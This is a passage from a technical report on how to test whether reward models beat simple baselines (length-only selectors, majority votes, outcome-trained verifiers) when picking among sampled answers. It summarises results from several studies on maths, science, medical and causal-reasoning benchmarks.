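Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, provide evidence that a current reward model can contribute a good deal beyond length. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with either a verifier that checks final answers or the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, training on the same web questions produced a win rate of 47.8% with the reward model and 35.1% with the verifier. Both win rates are length-controlled, meaning they are adjusted for differences in length.

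They also compared training on chat prompts scored by the reward model with training on maths prompts scored by a verifier. On Arena-Hard, another open-ended test, the chat-trained model scored 79.4% and the maths-trained one 64.2%. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the scores to 77.0% and 62.8%, so the lead shrank only from 15.2 points to 14.2. The lead can't be attributed entirely to the reward model, because the prompts also differed.

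These results are much more favorable to the reward model than the WebGPT figures. The two measures are not directly comparable, since one adjusts a judge's verdicts and the other breaks down the reward. Both also concern training, so a best-of-N result with a current reward model still needs its own comparison with a length-only selector.

### Shorter chains in reasoning tasks

Reasoning models write a long chain of working before they answer, and for these models it usually works better to select shorter chains than longer ones. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 responses to each question from four reasoning models. The questions were 90 problems from three mathematics competitions and the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. They compared the accuracy of the shortest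 chain, the longest and a random one.

| Generator | Maths: random | Maths: shortest | Maths: longest | GPQA: random | GPQA: shortest | GPQA: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 47.7% | 63.4% | 28.9% | 65.1% | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| R1-32B | 55.5% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 62.5% | 64.7% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.9% | 71.1% | 56.7% | 63.7% | 64.7% | 54.5% |
| R1-670B | 78.2% | 83.3% | 58.9% | 76.2% | 75.8% | 63.1% |

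On the maths problems, picking the shortest chain gained between 2.2 and 15.7 points over a random pick. A verifier that gained five points on such pools would look useful compared with the random baseline, but its whole gain might come from favouring short chains. The gain for any one generator is uncertain because each maths problem is worth 1.1 points, so the 2.2-point gain for QwQ-32B amounts to two problems. Picking the longest chain is more clearly harmful, since it did worse than a random pick for every generator on all three competitions and on GPQA.

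Hassid and colleagues propose that long chains reflect a less direct search. To test this, they counted words that often mark a change of course, such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively". For LN-Super-49B on the maths problems, correct chains had 106 of these words on average and incorrect ones had 269. Longer chains have more room for such words, so the researchers also compared chains of similar length. Correct chains still had fewer in almost all cases, with R1-670B on maths as the exception. This fits the idea that a model keeps starting again until it finds a good approach, then follows it to the end. The evidence is indirect, since "but" and "however" also occur in reasoning that is going well.

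Letting a model think longer can make it more accurate, even though the shorter of several attempts at the same problem tend to be better. When Guha and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 different limits on its thinking, its accuracy on AIME24 rose from 18.0% with no thinking to 51.3% with a limit of about 63,000 tokens.

Hard questions also need longer chains, so length has to be compared within each question. Hassid and colleagues grouped the maths problems by difficulty. On easy problems, LN-Super-49B's correct answers averaged 5,300 tokens and its incorrect answers 11,100. On hard problems, the averages were 12,400 and 16,800. Correct answers to hard problems were therefore longer, on average, than incorrect answers to easy ones.

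Hassid and colleagues excluded chains that had not finished by the limit of 32,768 tokens, many of which were stuck in a loop. Including these chains would make any selector that avoids them, such as a length rule, look better, as the one terrible candidate did in the earlier example. The study measured the length of the thinking rather than of the final answer shown to the user, so the shortest-chain rule uses information that a reward model reading only the final answer does not have.

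### Where the shortest-chain rule fails

Choosing the shortest chain did not always beat choosing one at random. QwQ-32B scored 72.3% on AIME 2025 with a random chain and 66.7% with the shortest, and R1-32B also scored slightly lower with the shortest chain on one competition. On the hardest third of the GPQA questions, correct chains were no shorter than incorrect ones for any of the four generators. R1-32B used 8,300 tokens on average when it was right and 7,800 when it was wrong.

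Guha and colleagues found a similar split between maths and science.

| Generator | AIME24: average | AIME24: shortest | AIME24: longest | GPQA: average | GPQA: shortest | GPQA: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.0% | 66.7% | 36.7% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 30.3% | 43.3% | 13.3% | 42.3% | 44.4% | 39.4% |
| s1-32B | 35.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 49.0% |
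| Sky-T1-32B | 30.7% | 30.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 40.9% | 42.4% |

Choosing the shortest response beat the average on AIME24 for three of the four models and on GPQA for two. Even on AIME24, a majority vote did better for at least one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where it scored 76.7%, ten points more than the shortest response.

Oddly, the shortest and the longest Sky-T1-32B responses on GPQA both did much worse than the average response. Perhaps responses of medium length were the most accurate, or perhaps there was an error in processing the answers. In the same experiments, the majority vote on GPQA scored between 25% and 30%, about 20 points below the average response, which is hard to believe if the votes were counted correctly.

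The lengths of right and wrong answers help explain the difference between the two benchmarks. On AIME24, the wrong answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were more than twice as long as its right ones (18,198 tokens against 7,817). On GPQA, the difference was smaller (6,622 against 5,034), and Sky-T1-32B's right and wrong answers were about the same length. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for a vote that favors short solutions, which beat a plain vote on AIME but not clearly on GPQA, where short and long solutions differed less in accuracy.

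The rule's relative performance can also vary between mathematical tasks. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), choosing the shortest chain beats a majority vote by 86.9% to 75.3% on Countdown, a number puzzle, but loses by 69.9% to 75.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Developers and researchers who need a baseline therefore cannot assume that a length rule that works on one benchmark will work on another.

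### A length-only selector on the same pool

The simplest control is to run the length rule on the same pools of responses as the reward model and report its score beside the random baseline. If a random pick scores 55%, the shortest response 67% and the reward model 68%, the reward model beats random selection by 13 points but the length rule by only 1. *Heimdall* (2025), a study of a learned verifier, includes a vote that favours short solutions among its comparison rules.

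Comparing the reward model and the length rule prompt by prompt makes the control more sensitive. Prompts where both choose the same response can't show which is better. Suppose that, out of 500 prompts, only the reward model is right on 50 and only the length rule is right on 30. The other 420, where both are right or both are wrong, don't help decide between them. The reward model leads by 20 prompts, or 4 percentage points. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the lead is probably real.

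*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) used a control of this kind for a different selection problem, choosing a tenth of a set of 77,000 preference pairs to train a reward model on. The method computes a reward for each response from the probabilities that a language model gives it before and after preference training. It then keeps the pairs with the smallest difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses, on the theory that a reward model learns most from close cases.

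Because this reward is a sum over tokens, length could influence the choice, and the pairs that the method kept were about 7% longer than average. Qi and colleagues therefore also trained a reward model on the longest tenth of the pairs. The model trained on random pairs scored 71.9% on RewardBench, the one trained on the longest pairs 73.0%, and the one trained on pairs chosen by their method 75.9%. Choosing by length gained 1.1 points over random pairs and choosing by reward gained 4.0, so length explains at most about a quarter of the gain. They report no margins of error for these scores, and the 1.1 points might be noise. The experiment tested ways of choosing training data, so it does not show how well a reward model would pick responses, but the same three-way comparison can be applied directly to that task.

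### Comparison within length bands

Even if a reward model beats the length rule, much of its success could still come from length. A researcher can test how well the model judges when length gives little help by comparing only responses to the same prompt that are about equally long.

The pool of five solutions from the start of the report contains six pairs of one correct and one wrong solution. The reward model ranked the correct solution higher in four of them. Only two of the six pairs are close in length, meaning that the longer solution is at most 25% longer than the shorter one. The reward model ranked C (300 tokens, correct) above B (350 tokens, wrong), but it also ranked A (400 tokens, wrong) above E (500 tokens, correct). Its accuracy therefore falls from four in six on all pairs to one in two on the close pairs, which is the same as guessing, although two pairs are far too few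 for a verdict.

The width of the bands has to suit the task. Singhal and colleagues' bands of 20 tokens work for answers of 100 or 200 tokens, but two reasoning chains of about 10,000 tokens will rarely be that close in length, so a percentage is more practical for them. Wide bands leave some of the length effect in place, as in the example, where the reward model scores the shorter solution higher in both matched pairs. Narrowing the bands reduces this effect but leaves few pairs to compare. The number of matched pairs should appear next to the result, since a reward model might look no better than chance only because almost no pairs were left to test.

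### Selection on what length does not predict

The third control keeps all the candidates. For each prompt, the researcher fits a line that predicts the reward score from response length, subtracts the predicted score from the actual one, and picks the candidate with the highest remainder. A response then wins only if it scores higher than expected for its length.

In the pool of five, the line falls by 0.135 for every 100 tokens and accounts for 91% of the variation in the scores. The remainders are:

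| Solution | Reward score | Score predicted from length | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.6 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| B (wrong) | 0.7 | 0.74 | −0.04 |
| C (correct) | 0.9 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| D (wrong) | 0.3 | 0.26 | +0.04 |
| E (correct) | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.03 |

The correct solution C still comes first. This is mildly encouraging, but the ranking depends on using a straight line. Because the scores fall steadily with length, a curve could pass through all five points and leave no remainder. Researchers should therefore fit the line or curve on other prompts, where they have many more responses and cannot tailor the fit to the result.

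A small calculation shows how to read the outcome. Under the ideal conditions described earlier, a selector's recovery rate equals its within-prompt correlation with quality. Write *a* for the correlation between the score and quality, *b* for that between the score and length, and *c* for that between length and quality. The recovery rate after removing length is then

(a − b × c) / √(1 − b²)

With b = 0.72, as on WebGPT, three reward models might look like this:

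| Recovery rate | Score reflects quality only through length (a = 0.22, c = 0.30) | Score adds information, length matters (a = 0.40, c = 0.30) | Score adds information, length is irrelevant (a = 0.40, c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| Longest response | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Score with length removed | 0% | 27% | 58% |

In the left-hand case, the reward model only measures length, with some noise, so the length rule beats it. In the middle case, the reward model recovers 27% of the headroom even with length removed, so it has learned something besides length. Removing length still makes its picks worse, because length is informative here. In the right-hand case, length only added noise, so removing it improves the picks. The control therefore tests both whether the reward model has learned anything besides length and whether it was right to use length.

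Dividing a score by length is a cruder form of the same idea. When Qi and colleagues divided each response's reward by its number of tokens before selecting pairs, the resulting model's RewardBench score fell from 75.9% to 74.2%. That is still 2.3 points above random selection, so more than half of the gain remained. But division does not necessarily remove the effect of length. If the original scores are unrelated to length, dividing by it makes them depend on it.

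### When length is part of quality

One objection to all three controls is that a longer answer may be better because it has room to cover an exception, give an example or explain a step that a short answer skips. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate aim when it comes with more information. Srivastava and colleagues class length as a surface feature, but also note that making an answer clearer can change its length. In such cases, removing the effect of length from the score also removes some of the quality that the reward model was supposed to measure.

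The objection is sound, but it affects the three controls differently. Using the length-only selector requires no assumption about whether length is good or bad. If the longest answers really are the best, its high score is valid, and it is fair to conclude that a developer could have had most of the benefit without a reward model. The two adjusted comparisons test only whether the reward model can distinguish good answers from bad ones when length does not reveal which is which, so a low score on them does not prove that the model's original picks were poor.

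A reward model that has learned to check whether an answer covers the necessary points should do reasonably well on new prompts, while one that has learned to favor longer answers will do well only where those happen to be better, and could do harm on questions that call for one sentence. Testing the same reward model on prompts where short answers are better would show which it has learned more convincingly than any statistical adjustment.

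### Evaluators that favour length

The controls all rely on the evaluation labels, which can also be biased toward length. If a judge scores long answers higher than they deserve, the longest-response rule and a reward model that favors long answers will both seem to improve on random selection. A reward model could even beat the longest-response rule by matching the judge's other biases, such as one toward lists and headings.

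Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their simulated judge. Their results suggest that it was not simply rewarding length, since the longest-of-eight responses on RLCD were about twice as long as the starting model's but won only 52% of comparisons. However, the longest responses could have had worse content, and the judge's bias toward length could have made up the difference. A better test would pad a response with restatements and check whether its label goes up.

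Answer keys avoid the problem, since a correct answer gets the same mark at any length. For open-ended tasks, researchers can use a length-adjusted win rate, as Yin and colleagues did. Like removing length from a reward score, though, this adjustment may also remove credit for real quality.

Another option is to ask the judge a narrower question. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, argue that judges who state a general preference can give too much weight to surface qualities. They instead ask whether a written procedure contains a failure, such as a missing step, that would prevent the user from reaching the goal. Each procedure must also have a set number of steps, which limits how much a model can gain by writing more. Their 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human annotators 80.5% of the time. Length could still matter a little, because the judge also counts severe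 vagueness as a failure and a longer step is less likely to be vague.

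## Does the reward model beat a vote on final answers?

Candidates' lengths and the agreement between them both provide information without a reward model. On tasks with a definite final answer, a majority vote picks the most common answer and ignores the reasoning. It is often a stronger baseline than a random pick, and several trained reward models fail to beat it.

### What a vote converges on

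As the pool grows, the share of candidates reaching each answer approaches the generator's probability of producing it. A vote over a large pool therefore returns the generator's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Suppose a generator gives the right answer to a problem in 40% of its samples and each of three wrong answers in 20%. A vote over five samples, with ties broken at random, is right 51% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples is right about 99% of the time.

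If all the wrong samples reach the same value, that value has a probability of 60%. The vote is then right 32% of the time with five samples and only 2% of the time with 101, while a random pick is right 40% of the time in both cases. The vote's accuracy depends on how the wrong answers are distributed, and adding samples can make either a wrong answer or the right one more likely to win.

### Where a reward model has room to do better

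If no candidate is correct, the vote and the reward model both fail. If the correct answer is the most common one, the vote selects it, so the reward model can at best match the vote. The reward model can therefore do better only when the correct answer is among the candidates but is tied with a wrong answer for most common or is less common than one.

Consider only the prompts that have both right and wrong candidates. Let *m* be the share of them on which the vote is wrong, *a* the reward model's accuracy on that share, and *e* its error rate on the rest. Then

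lead over the vote = m × a − (1 − m) × e

If the vote is wrong on 30% of these prompts, a reward model that is wrong on 7% of the prompts the vote gets right loses 4.9 points of accuracy there. To beat the vote overall, it has to be right on more than 16% of the prompts the vote gets wrong.

How researchers sample the pool of solutions affects how much room a reward model has to beat a majority vote. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the prompt from sample to sample to diversify the solutions. On a set of programming problems, adding different strategic instructions raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution among 100 samples from 82% to 90%. They find that a majority vote may gain nothing from such variety, so a deliberately varied pool is likely to favour the reward model over the vote.

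### One verifier, two tasks

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* reports results separately for prompts where most samples are wrong and prompts where most are correct. Its generator is Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model trained with reinforcement learning on each task until it stopped improving. The tasks are GSM8K and Countdown, which requires combining four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target.

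The verifier is a second copy of the generator, trained to produce the reasoning from the question and the answer. It scores a candidate by the per-token probability it assigns to the candidate's reasoning, given the question and the candidate's own answer. Training pushed this probability higher for correct solutions than for incorrect ones, which required an answer key, but the verifier doesn't need one to select among candidates.

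The test used 32 samples per prompt and included only mixed prompts, which have at least one correct and one incorrect sample. Every selector gets the same result on the other prompts. Oracle selection therefore scores 100% on the mixed prompts, and the recovery rates follow directly from that score.

| Selector | Countdown accuracy | Countdown recovery | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
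| Random pick | 56.1% | 0% | 63.8% | 0% |
| Generator's own confidence | 75.7% | 45% | 63.1% | −2% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 44% | 75.4% | 32% |
| Shortest chain | 86.9% | 70% | 69.9% | 17% |
| Inverse model | 96.9% | 93% | 76.5% | 35% |

On Countdown, the inverse model cuts the vote's error rate from 24.7% to 3.1%. The shortest-chain rule gets about half of that improvement by counting tokens, and the inverse model leads it by 10 points. On GSM8K, the inverse model beats a random pick by 12.7 points, compared with 11.6 for the vote. The 1.1-point difference amounts to about five of the 472 mixed prompts, which the study puts within noise.

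Leaving out the unmixed prompts also makes the gaps larger than a user would see. If the mixed prompts come from the full test sets (5,000 problems for Countdown and 1,319 for GSM8K), the lead over the vote across all prompts is about 15 points on Countdown and 0.4 points on GSM8K.

The near-tie on GSM8K conceals a large gain and a large loss:

| Mixed prompts | Number | Random pick | Majority vote | Inverse model |
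|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct samples in the minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, correct samples in the majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K, correct samples in the minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, correct samples in the majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

On GSM8K, the inverse model gained about 27 prompts over the vote where correct samples were in the minority and lost about 23 where they were in the majority. So it recognises some correct answers that the vote misses, but it overturns nearly as many that the vote gets right. On Countdown, it gained about 750 prompts where correct samples were in the minority and lost none where they were in the majority.

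A correct answer that appears in only 30% of the samples can still win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered, as in the first worked example. The study describes the vote as at or below random by construction when correct samples are in the minority, but its own Countdown figures are 38.8% for the vote and 19.6% for a random pick.

One plausible explanation for the inverse model's much larger win on Countdown is that a Countdown answer is a whole expression, which shows more of the solution than the single number that answers a GSM8K problem. The study gives this explanation for a related result. The vote may also have done worse because a Countdown problem can have several correct expressions. If the vote counted them as different answers, some of the correct votes were split. The large win is less useful in practice because anyone can check a Countdown expression by calculating it.

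With few samples, the verifier has a clearer advantage on GSM8K. It can accept the first sample that scores above a threshold, while a vote needs enough samples for one answer to build up a lead. At about two samples per prompt on average, the inverse model scored 74.7% and a vote with early stopping scored 69.4%. At about four, the scores were 75.2% and 74.6%.

### Trained verifiers that lose to the vote

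*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared four trained verifiers with a vote on the same pools of 12 candidates, all from Qwen3-235B. Three of the verifiers judge the reasoning step by step, and the fourth, AceMath-72B, is an outcome reward model.

| Selector | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
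| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| AceMath-72B | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 26.8% |
| Cross-model consensus | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Oracle | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

Three of the four verifiers did worse than the vote on MATH-500, although it tests the kind of mathematics they were built for. The fourth, AceMath-72B, beat the vote by two problems out of 500. All four did worse than the vote on the science questions in GPQA. The best verifier result was AceMath-72B's on AIME 2024, where it solved six more problems than the vote and matched the oracle. The size of that lead is uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but the result shows that a reward model can help when the generator's most common answer is often wrong.

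On MATH-500, all four verifiers had passed a check of whether their scores separate right candidates from wrong ones. A right candidate outscored a wrong one 74% to 86% of the time, depending on the verifier. If the check compared candidates from different problems, a verifier could pass it partly by giving higher scores on easy problems, as in Landesberg's data.

The cross-model consensus is Liu's own proposal. Qwen3-235B and three models from other developers each solve the problem once, and the selector picks a candidate with the panel's most common answer. This rule needs no training either, but unlike a vote on the pool, it uses new solutions from other models. When Liu counted the panel's answer directly, without requiring a match in the pool, it was right on 70.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 56.7% for perfect selection from the pool.

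A reward model that loses to this panel may therefore be losing because the panel adds the problem-solving ability of three more models. The comparison is still useful to anyone who could pay for either. Liu attributes the panel's success to different models making different mistakes. Errors were more strongly correlated between samples from one model (0.68) than between models from different families (0.47). Still, the whole panel gave the same wrong answer on 3% of the GPQA questions.

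### Combining the scores with the vote

A selector can combine votes and reward scores in a reward-weighted vote, which adds up the scores of the candidates that give each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. In the pool of five solutions from the start of the report, the wrong answer 12 has scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, for a total of 1.6. The correct answer 15 has scores of 0.9 and 0.5, for a total of 1.4. The weighted vote returns 12, as the plain vote does, while best-of-N returns 15.

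This result depends on where the scores' zero point is. Subtracting 0.3 from every score changes the totals to 0.7 for 12 and 0.8 for 15, so the weighted vote now returns 15. Training on preference pairs doesn't determine what constant, if any, should be added to or subtracted from the scores. Adding a large constant to every score makes the weighted vote act like a plain vote. If most scores are negative, an extra vote usually lowers an answer's total.

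*Majority of the Bests* proposes a combination that avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. The method repeatedly draws a small set of candidates from the pool, with replacement, keeps the highest-scoring one from each set, and takes a vote among those it kept. With sets of one, this is a plain vote. Very large sets almost always contain the top candidate, so the result approaches best-of-N. In the pool of five, the correct answer 15 wins 40% of the draws with sets of one, 48% with sets of two and 54% with sets of three, so the method returns it only when the sets have at least three candidates.

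The method applies the logic of voting to best-of-N. Suppose that, over many fresh pools, best-of-N would return the right answer 45% of the time and various wrong answers the rest of the time, each less often than the right one. Its pick from any one pool is then more likely to be wrong than right, but the answer it would return most often is correct. If best-of-N would return a wrong answer most often, the method does worse than best-of-N, because it nearly always returns that wrong answer, while best-of-N would sometimes return the right one.

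The paper compares these rules on MATH-500 with 128 samples per problem, three generators and two general-purpose reward models.

| Generator and reward model | Vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | 60.7% | 51.6% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 52.9% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ArmoRM | 66.4% | 60.6% | 67.1% | 68.5% |
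| Llama-3.1-8B, GRM | 60.7% | 56.7% | 63.6% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 52.9% | 55.0% | 56.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | 66.4% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 70.0% |

The reward model alone scored lower than the vote in five of the six settings, by as much as 9.1 points. Both combinations beat the vote in all six. Majority-of-the-Bests improved on best-of-N in 25 of the paper's 30 settings, which cover five benchmarks.

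The weighted vote was less dependable elsewhere. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, it scored 54.9% with Qwen2.5-3B and GRM, compared with 76.2% for the plain vote, 77.4% for Majority-of-the-Bests and 77.7% for best-of-N. Reward scores with an unsuitable zero point could cause a drop this large.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in medicine, with smaller gains. In *MedPRMBench*, they trained a process reward model on medical reasoning with planted errors. On new reasoning chains with planted errors, the model found the first error without an earlier false alarm 89% of the time. They then used it to choose among 64 candidate answers to multiple-choice medical questions, scoring each candidate by its weakest step.

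| Generator and question set | Vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 75.1% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | 62.6% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Meerkat-8B, MedQA | 75.8% | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| Meerkat-8B, MedMCQA | 62.7% | 60.5% | 63.2% |
| UltraMedical-8B, MedQA | 78.0% | 78.8% | 79.1% |
| UltraMedical-8B, MedMCQA | 66.2% | 65.7% | 66.8% |

Best-of-N again lost to the vote in five of six settings. The weighted vote won in all six, but by at most 1.1 points (14 of the 1,273 MedQA questions), and only that largest gain was statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons. Together, the six gains are somewhat stronger evidence than any one of them, but they are not independent because the settings share their questions and reward model.

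### When a reward model helps only in combination

Scores can improve a vote but do worse than it when used alone because best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, so one overrated wrong candidate can decide the outcome. In the medical study, wrongly flagging one step as an error can give a sound solution a low score, while a wrong solution keeps its high score if its error goes undetected. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all the candidates that share an answer, which cancels out some of these errors.

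An answer's weighted total is its number of votes times its average score. If 64 candidates split 33 to 31 between two answers, the answer with fewer votes wins once its average score is about 6.5% higher. If they split 48 to 16, its average has to be more than three times as high. When scores are positive, weighting therefore mostly changes the result of close votes. Beating the plain vote this way shows that the reward model's scores add useful information to the vote counts, but not that the model can find a correct answer few candidates reached.

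The right baseline for a weighted vote is the plain vote. UltraMedical-8B's 79.1% on MedQA would be a misleading measure of the reward model's ability, since the plain vote reaches 78.0% without it. A further control is to shuffle the scores among the candidates in each pool and rerun the weighted vote. If the shuffled scores do as well, the gain did not come from the reward model's judgement of individual candidates.

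### Where a vote is not a fair rival

Voting relies on correct candidates agreeing. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of a generator's samples are valid but divide evenly among four answers, at 15% each, while the other 40% share a single wrong answer. A random pick is right 60% of the time, but a vote over a large enough pool is almost always wrong. The wrong answer would still win if the valid samples were split evenly between only two answers, at 30% each.

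The test used causal-reasoning questions, many of which have several valid answers. For example, a question might include a diagram of causes and effects and ask for any set of variables that, if held fixed, removes the confounding between two others. Among 576 pools with at least one valid candidate, 226 (39%) had an invalid answer with more votes than any other.

The vote failed less completely than in the worked example, since it still beat the first sample by 1.6 to 7.8 points for all eight generators. But larger pools stopped helping. For one fine-tuned generator, the vote scored 32.5% with both 16 and 32 samples, while the score for a program that checked each candidate against the rules of causal inference rose from 51.6% to 57.9%.

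The reward model did no better than the vote, even though the vote was weak on these questions. On 1,111 pools of eight candidates, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 30.5%, the vote 30.8%, and the checking program 42.1%. The program's lead is unsurprising, because it tests validity by the same rule that the graders use, so it is less informative than the reward model's failure to beat a weak baseline.

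Voting is even harder to apply to proofs and open-ended text. All candidate proofs of a theorem end in the same statement, so comparing their conclusions can't separate good proofs from bad ones. Two good essays rarely match word for word, so there are few identical answers to count. Researchers can group responses by meaning or ask a language model which response best represents the pool, but Vaidya and colleagues point out that these methods still rely on agreement or a learned preference and do not test whether a response is valid.

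Code is an intermediate case, because programs written differently can still be compared by their outputs. Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on a shared set of inputs. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, programs passed the held-out tests 95.2% of the time when the whole panel agreed and 52.9% when it split. A vote is therefore a reasonable baseline for code that can be run. For essays or advice, a random pick and a length rule are safer.

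## Does the reward model add to an outcome check, or to solving the problem again?

A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right is a stronger baseline than the majority vote. If a reward model that scores each step does no better, the step labels, which usually cost far more, have not improved selection. On programming tasks, another baseline is to run tests. A capable model can also ignore the candidates' reasoning, solve the problem itself and pick a candidate with the same answer. If a verifier does no better than this, it may not be judging the candidates at all.

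### Training on outcomes and on steps

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K and trained verifiers to pick the best of many sampled solutions to its problems. As *V-STaR* (2024) explains, these verifiers were outcome reward models of the kind described at the start of the report. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained its outcome reward models in nearly the same way, but scored each solution using only the prediction at the last token instead of combining the predictions for all the tokens.

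A computer can produce outcome labels by checking answers, but step labels take more work. For their process reward model, Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark the steps of sampled solutions as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative step. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. If a solution is wrong, an outcome label shows only that it contains a mistake, while step labels also show where the first mistake is.

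Step labels can come from cheaper sources. Math-Shepherd, which *LeanPRM* (2026) lists among earlier methods, samples several ways of continuing from a step and checks how many reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* itself gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The source matters when interpreting a result. A model trained with Math-Shepherd's labels scores individual steps, but those labels come from the answer key, so if the model beats an outcome model, human judgement of the reasoning can't be the cause.

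### Turning step scores into one score

A process reward model gives each solution several scores, and a selector needs one. Common choices are the lowest step score, the product of all the step scores and the score of the last step. These can disagree completely, as in this invented example:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | ten steps, each 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.60 | 0.95 |
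| Q | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.73** | 0.90 |
| R | 0.95, 0.60, 0.90, 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.98** |

The minimum picks P, the product picks Q and the last step picks R. The product treats the scores as probabilities and estimates the chance that every step is right. Like the product over tokens, it favours shorter solutions, so the shortest-response rule is an important comparison.

The choice between the product and the minimum may matter little in practice. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems in 500. But researchers comparing two kinds of training label should use the same rule for both, or they can't tell whether the labels or the rule caused the difference.

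### The early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used GSM8K to compare both kinds of reward model with a vote among the solutions. Their 70-billion-parameter generator produced 96 solutions per problem. They checked the final answers and also had people look for wrong steps in solutions whose answers were right.

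| Selector | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In this experiment, the reward models' scores weighted the votes. The outcome model cut the error rate by 7.5 points. The process model cut it by only another 0.7 points, or about nine of the 1,319 test problems. The process model started from the outcome model's weights and was then trained on 1,560 solutions with human step labels, so the experiment tests what a small number of step labels can add to an outcome model.

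Lightman and colleagues had far more step labels and harder problems. They tested on 500 problems from a competition mathematics dataset, with 1,860 solutions to each. The process model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, well ahead of the outcome model, which did only slightly better than a majority vote. The process model's lead also grew with the number of candidates. On the easiest problems, the outcome model got slightly worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored highly.

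They also tested all three selectors on recent exams that could not have been in the generator's training data, using 100 solutions per question. These included AP exams, which cover introductory university material, and the AMC, a school mathematics competition.

| Exam (questions) | Majority vote | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus (45) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
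| AP Physics (45) | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (84) | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All (234) | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome model beats the vote overall only because of the AMC. Across the 150 AP questions, it was right about 72% of the time, compared with 77% for the vote and 84% for the process model. On the AMC, where the vote did badly, outcome labels alone were enough to get most of the process model's gain. The process model does beat the vote on these exams, but how much of its advantage requires step labels depends on the questions.

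These models' training sets were not comparable. The outcome model's was about ten times as large, while the process model's consisted mostly of wrong solutions that an earlier process model had rated highly. Weighting the vote by the process model's scores did not noticeably improve on best-of-N, although it did in the experiments with weaker reward models described earlier.

### When outcome labels are plentiful

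*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* combines limited step labels with many more outcome labels. Its main process models are trained on a fifth of PRM800K. Those that also use outcome labels are trained on three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. The accuracies below are averages over the six generators and five pool sizes described at the start of the report.

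| Reward model | Step labels | Outcome labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | – | – | 64.4% |
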